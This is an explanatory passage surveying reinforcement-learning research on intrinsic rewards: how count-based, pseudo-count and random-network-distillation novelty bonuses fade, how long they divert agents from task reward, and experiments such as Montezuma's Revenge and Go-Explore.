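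An agent can avoid noise and still learn poorly. Mittal and Gupta trained a model on 24 families of grid puzzles mixed with eight families of noise, and changed only the reward that guided the choice of what to study next. The share of training that went to noise was 25 per cent with random choice, 50 per cent with a reward for prediction error, and 22 per cent with a reward for progress on a fixed test set. It was lowest, at 18 per cent, with a reward based on errors in predicting features that reveal the agent's own actions. Yet that model's final accuracy was 0.347, below the 0.376 reached with random choice. The progress reward led to an accuracy of 0.387, close to the 0.391 of a scheduler that never chose noise. In these experiments, rewarding progress worked much better than rewarding prediction error but only slightly better than choosing at random.

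### Which subjects will go on paying?

These estimates measure progress the agent has already made. To decide what to study next, the agent must predict how much more it would learn by continuing. *Position* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) therefore defines interestingness as expected future compression progress and makes forecasting it the central problem. The 2008 theory already had the agent maximise its expected future rewards, but it left the forecasting to whatever learning method the engineer chose.

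Forecasts matter most when early visits to a subject bring no reward. If the robot could also choose a screen that saves nothing for three visits and 800 bits on the fourth, that screen would average 200 bits a visit, well above the hard pattern's 120. A robot that goes by past savings would give up on the screen after one visit, but one that could foresee the fourth visit would stay. Blad and colleagues point out that neural networks sometimes learn with a long plateau before an abrupt improvement, and that a reward for falling error is zero during the plateau. They designed their momentum-based reward with such cases in mind, but their experiments do not include one.

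An agent could try to learn these forecasts from experience, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber list several obstacles. The correct forecast keeps changing as the agent learns. Finding out how much reward a subject would have produced can require a full round of training. And when a network improves after training on thousands of examples, it is hard to tell which of them caused the improvement.

Another option is to ask a large language model which tasks people would find interesting, as the OMNI framework does. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice but doubt that it will work indefinitely. Machines and people know different things and learn in different ways, so a task that teaches a person something may teach a machine nothing. Current language models also have no special insight into what they are about to learn.

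The fuller version of the argument, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), asks how much an agent could infer from its record of past progress alone. Treat the agent's compressed history and a new object as a single string of bits. As the agent tries more complex models of this string, its best description stays the same length for a while and then drops whenever it discovers a regularity. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call the gap since the last drop the stagnation length. For two broad assumptions about which strings are likely, they prove that the chance of any further drop is roughly

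2^(−stagnation length)

up to a correction that depends on the length of the string. Each additional bit of stagnation halves the chance. The unit here is a bit of model complexity, so the formula does not imply that interest should halve with each fruitless visit.

According to this analysis, how recently the last saving occurred matters far more than the size or number of past savings. An agent following the formula would prefer a subject that saved a few bits just now to one that saved hundreds long ago. Learning-progress methods, by contrast, usually favour the subject with the largest recent improvement.

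The forecast also depends on what kind of world the agent expects. An agent with the length prior treats the data as if someone had typed them at random, so it considers short strings more likely. An agent with the algorithmic prior assumes that someone typed a random program that produced the data, so it favours strings with simple explanations. This second agent has reason to be more patient. If g is the number of bits between its best description so far and the complexity of the models it has already tried, it expects about g(g − 1)/4 times as much further progress as an agent with the length prior, or 95 times as much when g = 20. The speed prior also gives less weight to programs that run for a long time. An agent with this prior expects almost no further progress, since it should already have found any better description. Agents with the same history and objective could therefore disagree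 about whether to stay with a subject or leave it.

The time scale in these proofs grows faster than any computable function, so the proofs do not apply directly to real machines. To check the result at realistic scales, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems. The number of programs ranged from about 34 million in one system to 2.3 billion in another, and each ran for up to 100,000 steps. The longer it had been since the last improvement in compression, the less improvement remained on average. Under the speed prior, the prospects for further improvement were better than in the theory.

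Short programs may be a poor guide to richer subjects. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that living things and the weather have regularities at many levels, so each discovery raises new puzzles. For such subjects, they expect a long run of past discoveries to predict future progress better than the date of the latest one, though they have not yet found a formal assumption that captures this. An agent that judged only by recency might abandon such a subject during its first long period without a discovery.

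## How fast do novelty bonuses fade, and how long can they divert an agent?

Learning progress is hard to forecast, but a count-based bonus follows a formula that engineers choose in advance. We can therefore calculate how long it will divert an agent from actions that earn more task reward. The more task reward the agent gives up at each step, the sooner the diversion ends. If there is no task reward, the diversion may never end.

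### Two rates of fading

The usual bonus on the nth visit is β/√n. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) that the bonus uses a square root because an agent's uncertainty about an action also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Other methods use β/n, which fades faster. With β = 2, the two bonuses compare as follows.

| Visits | Latest bonus, β/√n | Total, β/√n | Latest bonus, β/n | Total, β/n |
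|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 17.3 | 0.08 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 37.2 | 0.02 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 397 | 0.0002 | 19.6 |

After a large number of visits N, the totals are roughly 2β√N and β ln N. Both grow without limit, although the bonus for each visit goes to zero. Other fading rewards have a limited total. A puzzle that gives 8 points, then 4, then 2, and keeps halving will never give more than 16. Even the bonus that fades more slowly soon falls behind a steady reward. By the 10,000th visit, a job worth 1 point per visit has given 10,000 points, compared with 397 from the bonus.

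Novelty bonuses last longer in a bigger world. If the household robot divides T visits evenly among K places, and sees each many times, it collects a total of about 2β√(KT) from the slower bonus. For the same number of visits, a house with 100 times as many places yields about ten times as much bonus.

### Counting visits in a large world

For camera images, which almost never repeat exactly, Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count. They extract it from a density model, a program that assigns each image a probability based on the images so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the robot sees it, and ρ′ the probability of the same image just afterwards. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ earlier sightings among n̂ images, these would be

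ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing an image once raises its probability from 2 per cent to 3 per cent, the image counts as having appeared about 1.9 times before. This number is its pseudo-count, N̂. If the probability rises only to 2.1 per cent, the pseudo-count is 19.6. The bonus in the experiments was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where the small constant limits the reward for a wholly new image to 0.5.

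They tested the method on *Freeway*, a video game in which a chicken crosses a road. The chicken alternated between waiting at the bottom for 250,000 frames and trying to cross for 250,000 frames. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was close to zero at first and grew with further crossings, but it also rose slightly while the chicken was only waiting, because the two scenes look partly alike. An activity can therefore lose some of its novelty while the agent is doing something else.

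How fast the bonus fades also depends on how the density model learns. A very simple model moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards each new observation. If α = 1/n at the nth observation, the pseudo-count equals the true count. If α is fixed at 0.01 and a robot spends a tenth of its time at the puzzle box, the box's pseudo-count stays at about 9.9 however long the robot has been going there, so the bonus stops shrinking. After 100 steps elsewhere, the pseudo-count drops to about 3.6 and the puzzle becomes more attractive again. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory of pseudo-counts requires the model's learning rate to decay over time.

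In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) use a cruder method. They multiply each image's features by a fixed random matrix and keep only the signs of the results, which gives a short code of k bits. Similar images tend to share a code, and the bonus is β/√n, where n counts the visits to that code. If k is too small, the attic may share a code with the bedroom and lose most of its bonus before the robot gets there. The bonus hardly fades if k is so large that almost every image has its own code. Tang and colleagues also tried codes learned by a neural network, which have to stay fairly consistent during training because the attic's count would start again if its code changed.

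### Random network distillation

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) compute the bonus with two neural networks instead of counting. The target network has random weights that never change, so it always turns the same image into the same arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor network is trained on the images the agent has seen to output the same numbers as the target. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, which tends to be large for unfamiliar images and to shrink as the predictor trains on similar ones.

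This bonus is also a prediction error, but the predictor has to guess a fixed function of the current image rather than what will happen next, so a coin toss adds no error of its own. Burda and colleagues considered the objection that a good enough predictor might copy the function on every possible image, which would remove the bonus from places the agent had never seen. They trained a predictor on pictures of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of pictures of another digit. Its error on new pictures of the other digit was high when it had trained on few such pictures and fell as that number rose, so it had not copied the function on every image.

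*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) shows that, for infinitely wide networks, the expected size of the bonus equals the variance among the predictions of many networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The bonus then measures how much these networks still disagree after training.

There is no simple formula for how fast this bonus fades with repeated visits. The rate depends on how the predictor happens to learn, as Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*. Engineers can change the rate without changing the reward formula. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of a game in parallel, they trained the predictor on a smaller share of the data to keep the bonus fading at the same rate.

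Fang and colleagues make the rate of fading more predictable by adding noise to the target. Each time the agent visits a state, the target's output is a fresh random draw with a fixed mean and a variance of σ². After n visits, the best predictor outputs the average of the n draws, whose expected squared distance from the true mean is σ²/n. They use the real predictor's squared distance from the true mean as the bonus and bound it by σ²/n plus a term for how far that predictor lags behind the best one. Their derivation treats the current predictor as fixed, although it has trained on the same draws.

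### How long a diversion lasts

Say that the robot can carry cups for 1.0 point per step or sort buttons for 0.6. It has carried so many cups that they no longer earn a bonus, but button-sorting is new. The robot knows both payoffs, can switch at any step, and always picks the activity with the highest current sum of task reward and bonus. It sorts buttons as long as

0.6 + β/√n > 1.0

If Δ is the difference in task reward, here 0.4, the condition is β/√n > Δ, which holds until n reaches (β/Δ)². With β = 2, the limit is (2/0.4)² = 25 visits. For the faster-fading bonus, the condition is β/n > Δ, and the limit is β/Δ = 5 visits.

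The robot loses Δ points of task reward on each visit, so it loses β²/Δ = 10 points in total with the slower bonus and β = 2 points with the faster one. This gap widens as Δ shrinks. If buttons gave 0.8 points, the robot would make 100 visits and lose 20 points with the slower bonus, but would make 10 visits and still lose 2 points with the faster one. Each additional pastime adds its own diversion, so a house with 1,000 pastimes that each give 0.6 points could divert the robot for 25,000 steps under the slower bonus.

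If carrying cups is also new at first, the robot still visits the buttons at most 25 times, but it spreads those visits over a much longer time. It makes its tenth visit after carrying about 74 cups, its twentieth after about 1,800, and its twenty-fourth after nearly 59,000. An observer could watch the robot carry cups for tens of thousands of steps before it goes back to the buttons once more.

Some bonuses never fade completely. Tang and colleagues describe a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payoffs, in which each machine's bonus is √(2 ln t/n), where t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays of that machine. A neglected machine's bonus slowly rises, so the agent keeps coming back to it. If two machines' average pay differs by 0.4, the formula implies about 51 plays of the worse one in the first 1,000 steps and about 168 in the first million.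 *Little Exploration is All You Need* (2023) argues that these lasting bonuses lead an agent to spend time on options that need little exploration, and suggests that a faster-fading bonus may do better on many problems.

### Distance, planning and old estimates

The limit of 25 visits no longer holds if switching takes time. Suppose the buttons are 15 steps from the cups, walking earns no reward, and the robot has a discount factor of 0.99. For a robot already at the buttons, the 15-step delay reduces the value of cups from 1.0 to 0.86 points per step. It therefore stays until 0.6 + 2/√n falls below 0.86, after 59 visits. If the cups were 51 steps away, it would never go back, because discounting would reduce their value below the 0.6 it gets for buttons without any bonus.

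Whether the robot sets out for the buttons depends on whether its plan accounts for the bonuses fading. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a method called MBIE-EB, which adds β/√n to the estimated reward of each action and computes the best plan as if the bonuses would stay at their current size. It revises the plan as the counts rise. In the 15-step example, a robot that planned this way would value the trip at about 224 points and staying with the cups at 100, so it would go. A robot that foresaw the fading would value the trip at about 84 points, so it would stay.

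Agents that learn their estimates from experience are slow to react to changes in a bonus. Tang and colleagues note that a method like MBIE-EB spreads the effect of a bonus to every state at once, whereas a deep-learning agent spreads it only as fast as it gathers experience. Their agent also has to reach a new place by chance before it can earn a bonus there. Once the bonus has faded, the old estimates may still draw the agent back. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) suggests keeping separate estimates for task reward and for bonuses, so that engineers can stop the exploration immediately by setting the weight of the bonus estimates to zero. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) addresses the lag with a training penalty that keeps the network able to learn as the novelty signal changes.

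### When novelty is the only reward

If neither cups nor buttons earn any task reward, Δ is zero and the formula sets no limit. The robot picks whichever activity has the larger bonus, which is always the one it has done less often. It makes the same choice whether the bonuses are 2 and 1.9 or 0.002 and 0.0019. A robot with three rooms visits them in the same order on its millionth round as on its first. Planning ahead doesn't change this, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't alter the best policy.

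For these one-step choices, β/√n and β/n produce the same rotation, but they can differ when the robot chooses between routes. For example, one route might pass through two rooms the robot would be visiting for the third time, and another through a new room and one it would be visiting for the 10,000th time. With β = 1, the β/√n bonuses total 1.15 for the first route and 1.01 for the second, so the robot takes the first. The β/n bonuses total 0.67 and 1.00, so it takes the second.

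A robot that learns by trial and error may not be able to detect such small differences. *Composable Planning with Attributes* (2018) points out that when the bonus goes to zero everywhere, finding the best policy becomes a degenerate problem, since every policy earns almost nothing. It instead uses a reward that increases with t/N, the total number of steps divided by the number of visits to the current state. If the robot divides its time evenly among 50 states, t/N stays at 50 and the reward does not fade. The plain 1/√N bonus still worked well in the strategy game *StarCraft*, where much was left to discover.

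With some learning rules, an agent whose rewards fade sticks with its old choices instead of rotating among the options. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that have no task reward and choose which of several quantities to observe and learn to predict. One agent adjusts its preference for an action in proportion to the difference between the action's reward and the recent average reward. If every reward shrinks to a thousandth of its former size, the preferences change a thousand times more slowly, so the agent keeps favouring whatever it favoured before.

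Linke and colleagues also show that a reward for learning can fail to fade because of how the learner updates its predictions. One of their rewards is the size of the change in the agent's prediction. If the learner always moves its prediction a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest observation, its prediction of a noisy quantity never settles, so the agent keeps getting reward. The prediction does settle, and the reward fades, if the learner takes smaller steps when its errors keep changing sign. Among the 14 rewards they compared, simple measures of the amount of learning worked most reliably when the learners could adjust their steps in this way.

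### Rescaling a shrinking bonus

The size of a prediction-error bonus can vary greatly between environments and during training. Burda and colleagues therefore divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, which are the discounted sums of bonuses. This makes it easier to use the same settings in many games, but it can also undo the fading. If all the bonuses fall to a hundredth of their former size, the standard deviation of the returns does too, and once the running estimate catches up, the rescaled bonuses are as large as they were at the start. If the task reward has not changed, the bonuses then regain their original weight relative to it.

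The effect is large even if the estimate adjusts slowly. With the same 0.4 difference in reward, an unscaled bonus of 1/√n for sorting buttons keeps the robot sorting them for about six visits. If the engineers divide each bonus by the standard deviation of all the button bonuses so far, the robot keeps sorting buttons for about 15,000 visits. The diversion ends only because the early, large bonuses stay in the record. If the record covered only recent bonuses, the robot would never go back to the cups.

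Rescaling thus works like raising β as the bonus falls. The engineers fixed the rescaling rule in advance, so the robot's objective has not changed, but the limit of (β/Δ)² visits no longer applies. For bonuses in general, *The many faces of optimism* instead recommends reducing their weight on a suitable schedule.

### What an agent loses when its bonus fades too fast

When an agent has to learn the payoffs, a bonus also protects it from bad luck. An excellent activity may yield low payoffs the first few times, and without a bonus the agent might never try it again. Strehl and Littman prove that, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, MBIE-EB has settings that keep the agent's policy within ε of the best possible from its current state at all but a limited number of steps, with probability at least 1 − δ. Apart from logarithmic factors, this limit is a polynomial in the numbers of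 states and actions, 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ). The theorem doesn't restrict when the bad steps occur.

The proof needs a very large bonus. For rewards between 0 and 1, it sets

β = (1/(1 − γ)) × √(ln(2SAm/δ)/2)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The agent ignores everything it learns about an action after trying it m times, so the bonus stops shrinking at β/√m, which is small enough to keep the policy within the tolerance. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem calls for an m of around a trillion, which makes β about 430. At that size, the bonus could hold the robot at the buttons for more than a million visits.

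Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, prove that a bonus fading faster than 1/√n cannot provide this kind of guarantee. Their theorem covers any bonus never larger than β/nᵖ, for a constant β and some p above 1/2. For every such bonus there is an environment in which, with probability greater than 0.15, the agent falls short of the best policy by more than a fixed amount for an unlimited number of steps.

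The proof uses two slot machines. The first pays 1 point with probability 3/4, and the second always pays slightly less than 3/4. The agent knows only the second machine's payoff. After n plays of the first machine, the agent's estimate of its average payoff is typically off by about 0.43/√n. A bonus of 2/n is larger than this error at first but smaller after about 21 plays. From then on, an ordinary run of bad luck can push the estimate plus the bonus below the second machine's payoff. The agent then switches to the second machine and, because it no longer plays the first, never learns that the first pays more on average.

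The loss in this example is small. With β = 2 and p = 1, the second machine's payoff is only about 0.023 points below the first's. Kolter and Ng call the setting "fairly extreme". They also prove a guarantee for a bonus of β/(1 + n), where n includes imaginary visits that represent the agent's initial beliefs. With β = 2H², where H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, an agent using this bonus comes within ε of the best Bayesian policy at all but a polynomial number of steps. That policy earns the most on average over the next H steps, given the agent's beliefs. The Bayesian policy can also give up on the better machine for good, because learning more may not increase its total reward within H steps.

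Kolter and Ng tuned both bonuses in a small test with five states, and the agent with the faster-fading bonus earned more than the agent with MBIE-EB's. The best β was 2.5 for each, whereas Kolter and Ng's theorem would require 72. Engineers who choose β by experiment may therefore have no guarantee, even with the slower-fading bonus.

The negative theorem also affects rewards for learning. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of density models, the information gain from seeing an image is at most 1/N̂. The same limit applies to prediction gain, a variant of compression progress equal to ln ρ′ − ln ρ. When the agent can count its visits exactly, bonuses proportional to either quantity fade too fast for a guarantee like Strehl and Littman's. An agent that follows them may abandon a good activity because it has almost stopped learning about it, even though its estimate of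 the activity's reward is still wrong.

Fast fading does less harm when the agent explores first and gets its task later. In *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020) study an agent that gathers data without any task reward and must then be able to find a good policy for whatever reward it receives. They use bonuses that scale with 1/n, and their upper bound on the number of practice runs the agent needs is lower than the previous best by a factor of H, the length of a run. This agent has no second slot machine with a known payoff to divert it from exploring, and a separate rule determines when it has enough data.

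## What happened in experiments as the bonus faded?

The calculations about cups and buttons assume an agent that knows the size of every bonus, but an agent learning to play a video game has to estimate its bonuses while they shrink. In experiments, such agents moved on from things that had become familiar. However, they were often slow to detect that a bonus had gone, and some seem to have become unable to return to places they had barely explored.

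### Scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*

Burda and colleagues first trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* using only the bonus from random network distillation as a reward. They used the game's points only to measure performance. Scores rose for a while, because an agent has to pick up keys and open doors to see new rooms. But once handling the objects had become repetitive, the agent had no incentive to keep doing it, and the scores did not stay high. In the setting that led to the most exploration, four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700, above the human average of 4,753, and one run found 21 rooms (the first level has 24).

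This looks like the agents changed targets while their objective stayed the same. However, Burda and colleagues tracked scores and rooms over training, not the bonus that each object still offered. They inferred their explanation for the falling scores from the agents' behaviour, and unstable learning could produce a similar curve.

The agents explored more when a "game over" did not cut off the sum of future bonuses. Burda and colleagues compare this to a person attempting a tricky jump to a secret room, for whom the real penalty for failing is having to replay the dull early part of the game. The difference was smaller in agents that also received the game's points, probably because the points preserved useful behaviour that an agent seeking only novelty would have dropped.

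Agents with both kinds of reward averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for agents without a bonus. The bonus also raised the average from 105 to 8,666 in *Private Eye* and from 0 to 1,859 in *Venture*. It made little difference in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and no agent found any positive reward in *Pitfall!*.

A rival agent had the same design except that its bonus was its error in predicting features of the next screen. It averaged only 400 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game was set to repeat the player's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict whether one more step would take it through. Its prediction error there never went away, so it kept earning the bonus, which is an example of the noisy-TV problem.

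After collecting all the points it could reliably get, the main agent often turned to dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Consistent with this, the bonus over one long episode spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

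When the agent cannot reach any more task reward, even a small bonus can decide what it does, and rescaling the bonuses may have strengthened this effect. But Burda and colleagues noticed the behaviour by watching the agent play. They did not report how much time it took up, or whether the skull would eventually have lost its novelty and the agent would have moved on.

The agent also used its keys too early. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. To get through the last two doors, the agent must leave two easier ones shut, although opening them would bring an immediate reward. It rarely left them shut. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus handles local exploration but not plans that require coordinated decisions over a long time.

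### Frontiers that nothing leads back to

An agent can also abandon a place that still has plenty of novelty. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) calls this failure detachment, and describes intrinsic reward as a resource that the agent consumes.

Suppose the household robot explores half of the west wing, then wanders by chance into the east wing and spends a month there. The far rooms of the west wing still carry their full bonuses, but the robot has used up the bonuses along the corridor that leads to them. Training on the east wing has also overwritten much of what its network learned about the west, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The robot would have to find the corridor again with no bonuses along the way.

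*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes detachment to a distant bonus combined with forgetting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 is worth 0.37 to a robot 100 steps away and 0.007 to one 500 steps away. A robot with a perfect memory might still go back from 100 steps away, but from 500 it would probably find something more rewarding to do.

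One possible remedy is to let bonuses grow back. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points to Sutton's 1990 agent Dyna-Q+, whose bonus for a state grew with the time since the agent last visited it. Regrowing bonuses also give an agent a reason to check whether a familiar place has changed. Ecoffet and colleagues object that such an agent could repeat the same cycle of exploring, leaving and forgetting indefinitely.

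The other proposed failure, derailment, occurs when an agent is drawn back to a distant place but cannot get there. Most agents take some random actions to discover things. If one action in 100 is random, and a route takes 300 steps with no room for error, only about 5 per cent of attempts will succeed.

Go-Explore, the method the 2019 paper is named after, keeps an archive of the places it has reached and how it reached them. It picks one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then starts exploring. It may favour places it has rarely visited, so it can still become less likely to pick a place as that place becomes familiar, but the archive keeps a record of the place and how to reach it, which the agent cannot forget.

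*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, against a previous best of 11,618, and 6,954 on *Pitfall!*, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same rules. The version that earned these scores returned to places by restoring a saved state of the game, which a robot in a real house could not do. Another version had to make its own way back, but it used information about rooms, positions and keys that the researchers had chosen for it. It averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 on *Pitfall!*.

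These scores show that remembering and returning help a great deal, but not how often detachment caused earlier failures. Ecoffet and colleagues offer detachment as a hypothesis and illustrate it with a hypothetical agent between two mazes. Their most detailed evidence concerns derailment. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf. With a count-based bonus, it found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used for exploring. The arm touched and grasped the object in all 20 runs. In 18 of them, though, grasps were at least ten times rarer than touches, so the arm seems to have discovered grasping without learning to repeat it.

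### Why learners lag behind the bonus

In detachment, the agent's estimates of distant rewards are too low. They can also be too high, because many agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on old samples from it. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that the usual method computes each bonus when the agent has the experience and never updates the stored value.

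Suppose the robot has visited the puzzle 100 times, receiving a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit. Its next bonus will be about 0.1, but the stored bonuses average 0.19. An agent that learned equally from all of them would value the puzzle at nearly twice its current bonus. The ratio stays close to two as visits accumulate, so more visits would not correct the overestimate.

Agents also tend to update their policies too slowly. Whitney and colleagues describe an agent that works out which state is the most novel, goes there, and stays for the rest of the episode. The state stops being novel after a few steps, but the agent doesn't update its policy until it has wasted most of the episode there.

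Their remedy is to train two policies on the same experience. The task policy learns only from the task reward, while the exploration policy learns only from the bonus. The program recalculates the bonus whenever it needs it, so the exploration policy can adapt much faster without disturbing the task policy. While gathering data, the agent favours actions that both policies rate highly. The engineers use the task policy alone when they want the job done.

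Whitney and colleagues compared this method with a standard learner and with the same learner plus an ordinary bonus. They used four simulated control tasks and a harder version of each, in which rewards were sparse and the agent started from fewer positions. The ordinary bonus significantly hurt performance on two of the original tasks and made no difference on the other two. On the harder versions, it helped on two and hurt on two. The agent with separate policies did at least as well as the standard learner on every task, and learned much faster on the harder ones.

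Estimating task reward and bonus separately was not enough to produce this benefit. In another test, an agent that did this but used a single policy to maximise their sum never did better than the agent with the ordinary bonus. Directed exploration can also be slower than random movement when the goal is easy to find by chance, as it was in a test with a tiny target close to the starting point.

A similar method did less well when exploring conflicted with the task. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) used a hallway with a goal partway along it and, in some versions, empty cells beyond. The agent earns 1 point the first time it reaches the goal and another for every ten steps it stays there. It loses 0.01 points whenever it moves right or stays still. A novelty bonus helps the agent find the goal,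 then draws it away to the empty cells.

In the longest such hallway, agents without a bonus averaged 0.42 over training. A count-based bonus reduced this to −0.06, and separate policies raised it only to 0.22. With a prediction-error bonus, a single policy averaged 0.64 and separate ones averaged 0.97, but results varied widely between runs. Elsewhere, separate policies sometimes reached high scores with up to 40 per cent less training. One version, based on a different learning algorithm, failed in almost every hallway.

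Schäfer and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus and how fast it faded. Slow fading disrupted training, while fast fading left too little incentive to explore. In the hallway, even small changes in the bonus's weight could determine whether an agent learned anything. Separate policies worked across a wider range of settings but did not remove the problem.

Many of the hallway agents reached the goal and then moved back and forth between it and the neighbouring cell. Schäfer and colleagues attribute this to the task's rewards. Staying still brings a small penalty at every step and a reward only after ten steps, so the agents rarely discovered that it was worthwhile. On this account, the bonus did not cause the movement, though it might look that way to an observer. The experiment measured the agents' scores but not which cells drew them as the bonus faded.

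### Agents that can see their own counts

Creus Castanyer and Romoff instead showed the agent how often it had visited each state. In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 exact actions, three of the learning algorithms they tested came close to the best possible score only when the agent could see these counts. One of the three had a memory and could in principle have learned to count for itself, but it still did better when given the counts.

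They also compared their method against separate policies in a test called DeepSea. The agent descends a square grid one row at a time, stepping left or right, and finds the reward only if it steps right in every row. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, which discourages agents from going right before they have found the reward. The best possible score is 0.99. The table also includes the scores that Schäfer and colleagues reported for agents that had a count-based bonus but neither remedy. A2C, PPO and DQN are standard learning algorithms.

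| Algorithm | Treatment | 20 rows | 24 rows | 30 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Bonus only | 0.74 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| A2C | Separate policies | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| A2C | Sees its counts | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| PPO | Bonus only | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| PPO | Separate policies | −0.01 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| PPO | Sees its counts | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DQN | Separate policies | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
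| DQN | Sees its counts | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

On the harder grids, the DQN version of Creus Castanyer and Romoff's method did better than agents with the bonus alone, but the other two versions mostly did worse. Their conclusion that the method does better on these grids therefore holds only for DQN. At 20 rows, an agent with neither remedy got the best score in the table. The two teams also used different implementations, so small differences mean little. Seeing the counts seems to help some learners a lot and others not at all.

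A smaller test by Creus Castanyer and Romoff bears more directly on drift. They took agents that had already learned to explore mazes and gave them false counts showing every location except one as visited. The agents headed for that location. Nothing else about the maze had changed and the agents received no further training, so the counts alone must have determined where they went. These agents could therefore change targets without any change in their learned policy. However, the evidence consists of example routes, with no success rate over many trials.

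### Does an old bonus leave a lasting trace?

A network that learned from a bonus may still differ from one that never received it, even after the bonus has faded to nothing. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) looked for lasting effects of temporary changes in training. They first trained a network to classify photographs, making 2,500 passes through the full set and altering the data for the first 1,000. In one version, every label was wrong at the start, and they corrected some after each pass until all were right.

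After another 1,500 rounds with correct labels, the network classified its training pictures almost as well as one that had never seen a wrong label. But it did significantly worse than that network on new pictures, and further training did not fix this. Training on a small set of pictures that gradually grew had a similar effect.

Igl and colleagues then tested game-playing agents. From time to time, they replaced an agent's network with a fresh one trained to imitate it, so that no network went through all of the training. The agents became better at crossing chains of rooms with new layouts, and their average score rose on unfamiliar levels of six other games. This supports the idea that ordinary reinforcement learning also has lasting effects on a network.

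A fading bonus could plausibly leave such traces, because it first trains the network to value a place highly and later trains it not to, much as the wrong labels did. But Igl and colleagues did not study bonuses. Their agents' training changed because the agents' own behaviour and estimates improved, and the harm they found was poorer performance in new situations. They did not test whether an agent stays attracted to something it was once rewarded for. That would require training some agents with a bonus and others without, then comparing them after the bonus had gone.

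### Letting evolution set the weights

Engineers can also change how much weight a bonus carries during training. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026), evolutionary algorithms chose the weights. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, they received small rewards for changing something, for novelty and for being near the goal. Each candidate schedule set the weights of these three rewards throughout training, and an agent trained under it from scratch. The algorithms kept and varied the schedules whose agents scored best on the task. Each agent's schedule was fixed before training started, so its objective stayed the same even though the weights changed.

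All four algorithms produced schedules that gave novelty the most weight at the start. The schedule that did best on this task shifted its emphasis to nearness in the last third of training. Its agents averaged 0.744, compared with 0.668 for agents with the task reward alone. The other three schedules still gave novelty the most weight at the end, but novelty had less influence than those weights suggest because its reward was 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state. After 10,000 visits, even a large weight would have multiplied a reward of only 0.01.

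The improvement is modest, each schedule had only ten runs, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not test for statistical significance. On a second task, the best schedule scored 0.902, against 0.871 for the task reward alone, while two others each scored 0.266 because seven of their ten runs earned nothing. Equal weights throughout scored zero on both tasks, as did a schedule modelled on human development, which emphasised changing things first, then novelty, then nearness. These agents did much worse with poorly chosen extra rewards than with the task reward alone.

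### Fading rewards for language models

Researchers have also used similar rewards to train language models. Engineers often train a model to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Song, Kempe and Munos found that this can make a model's answers less varied, even on the problems it trains on. One of their remedies is a count-based bonus for final answers that the model has rarely given to a problem. Counting is easier here than in a video game because many differently worded solutions end in the same number.

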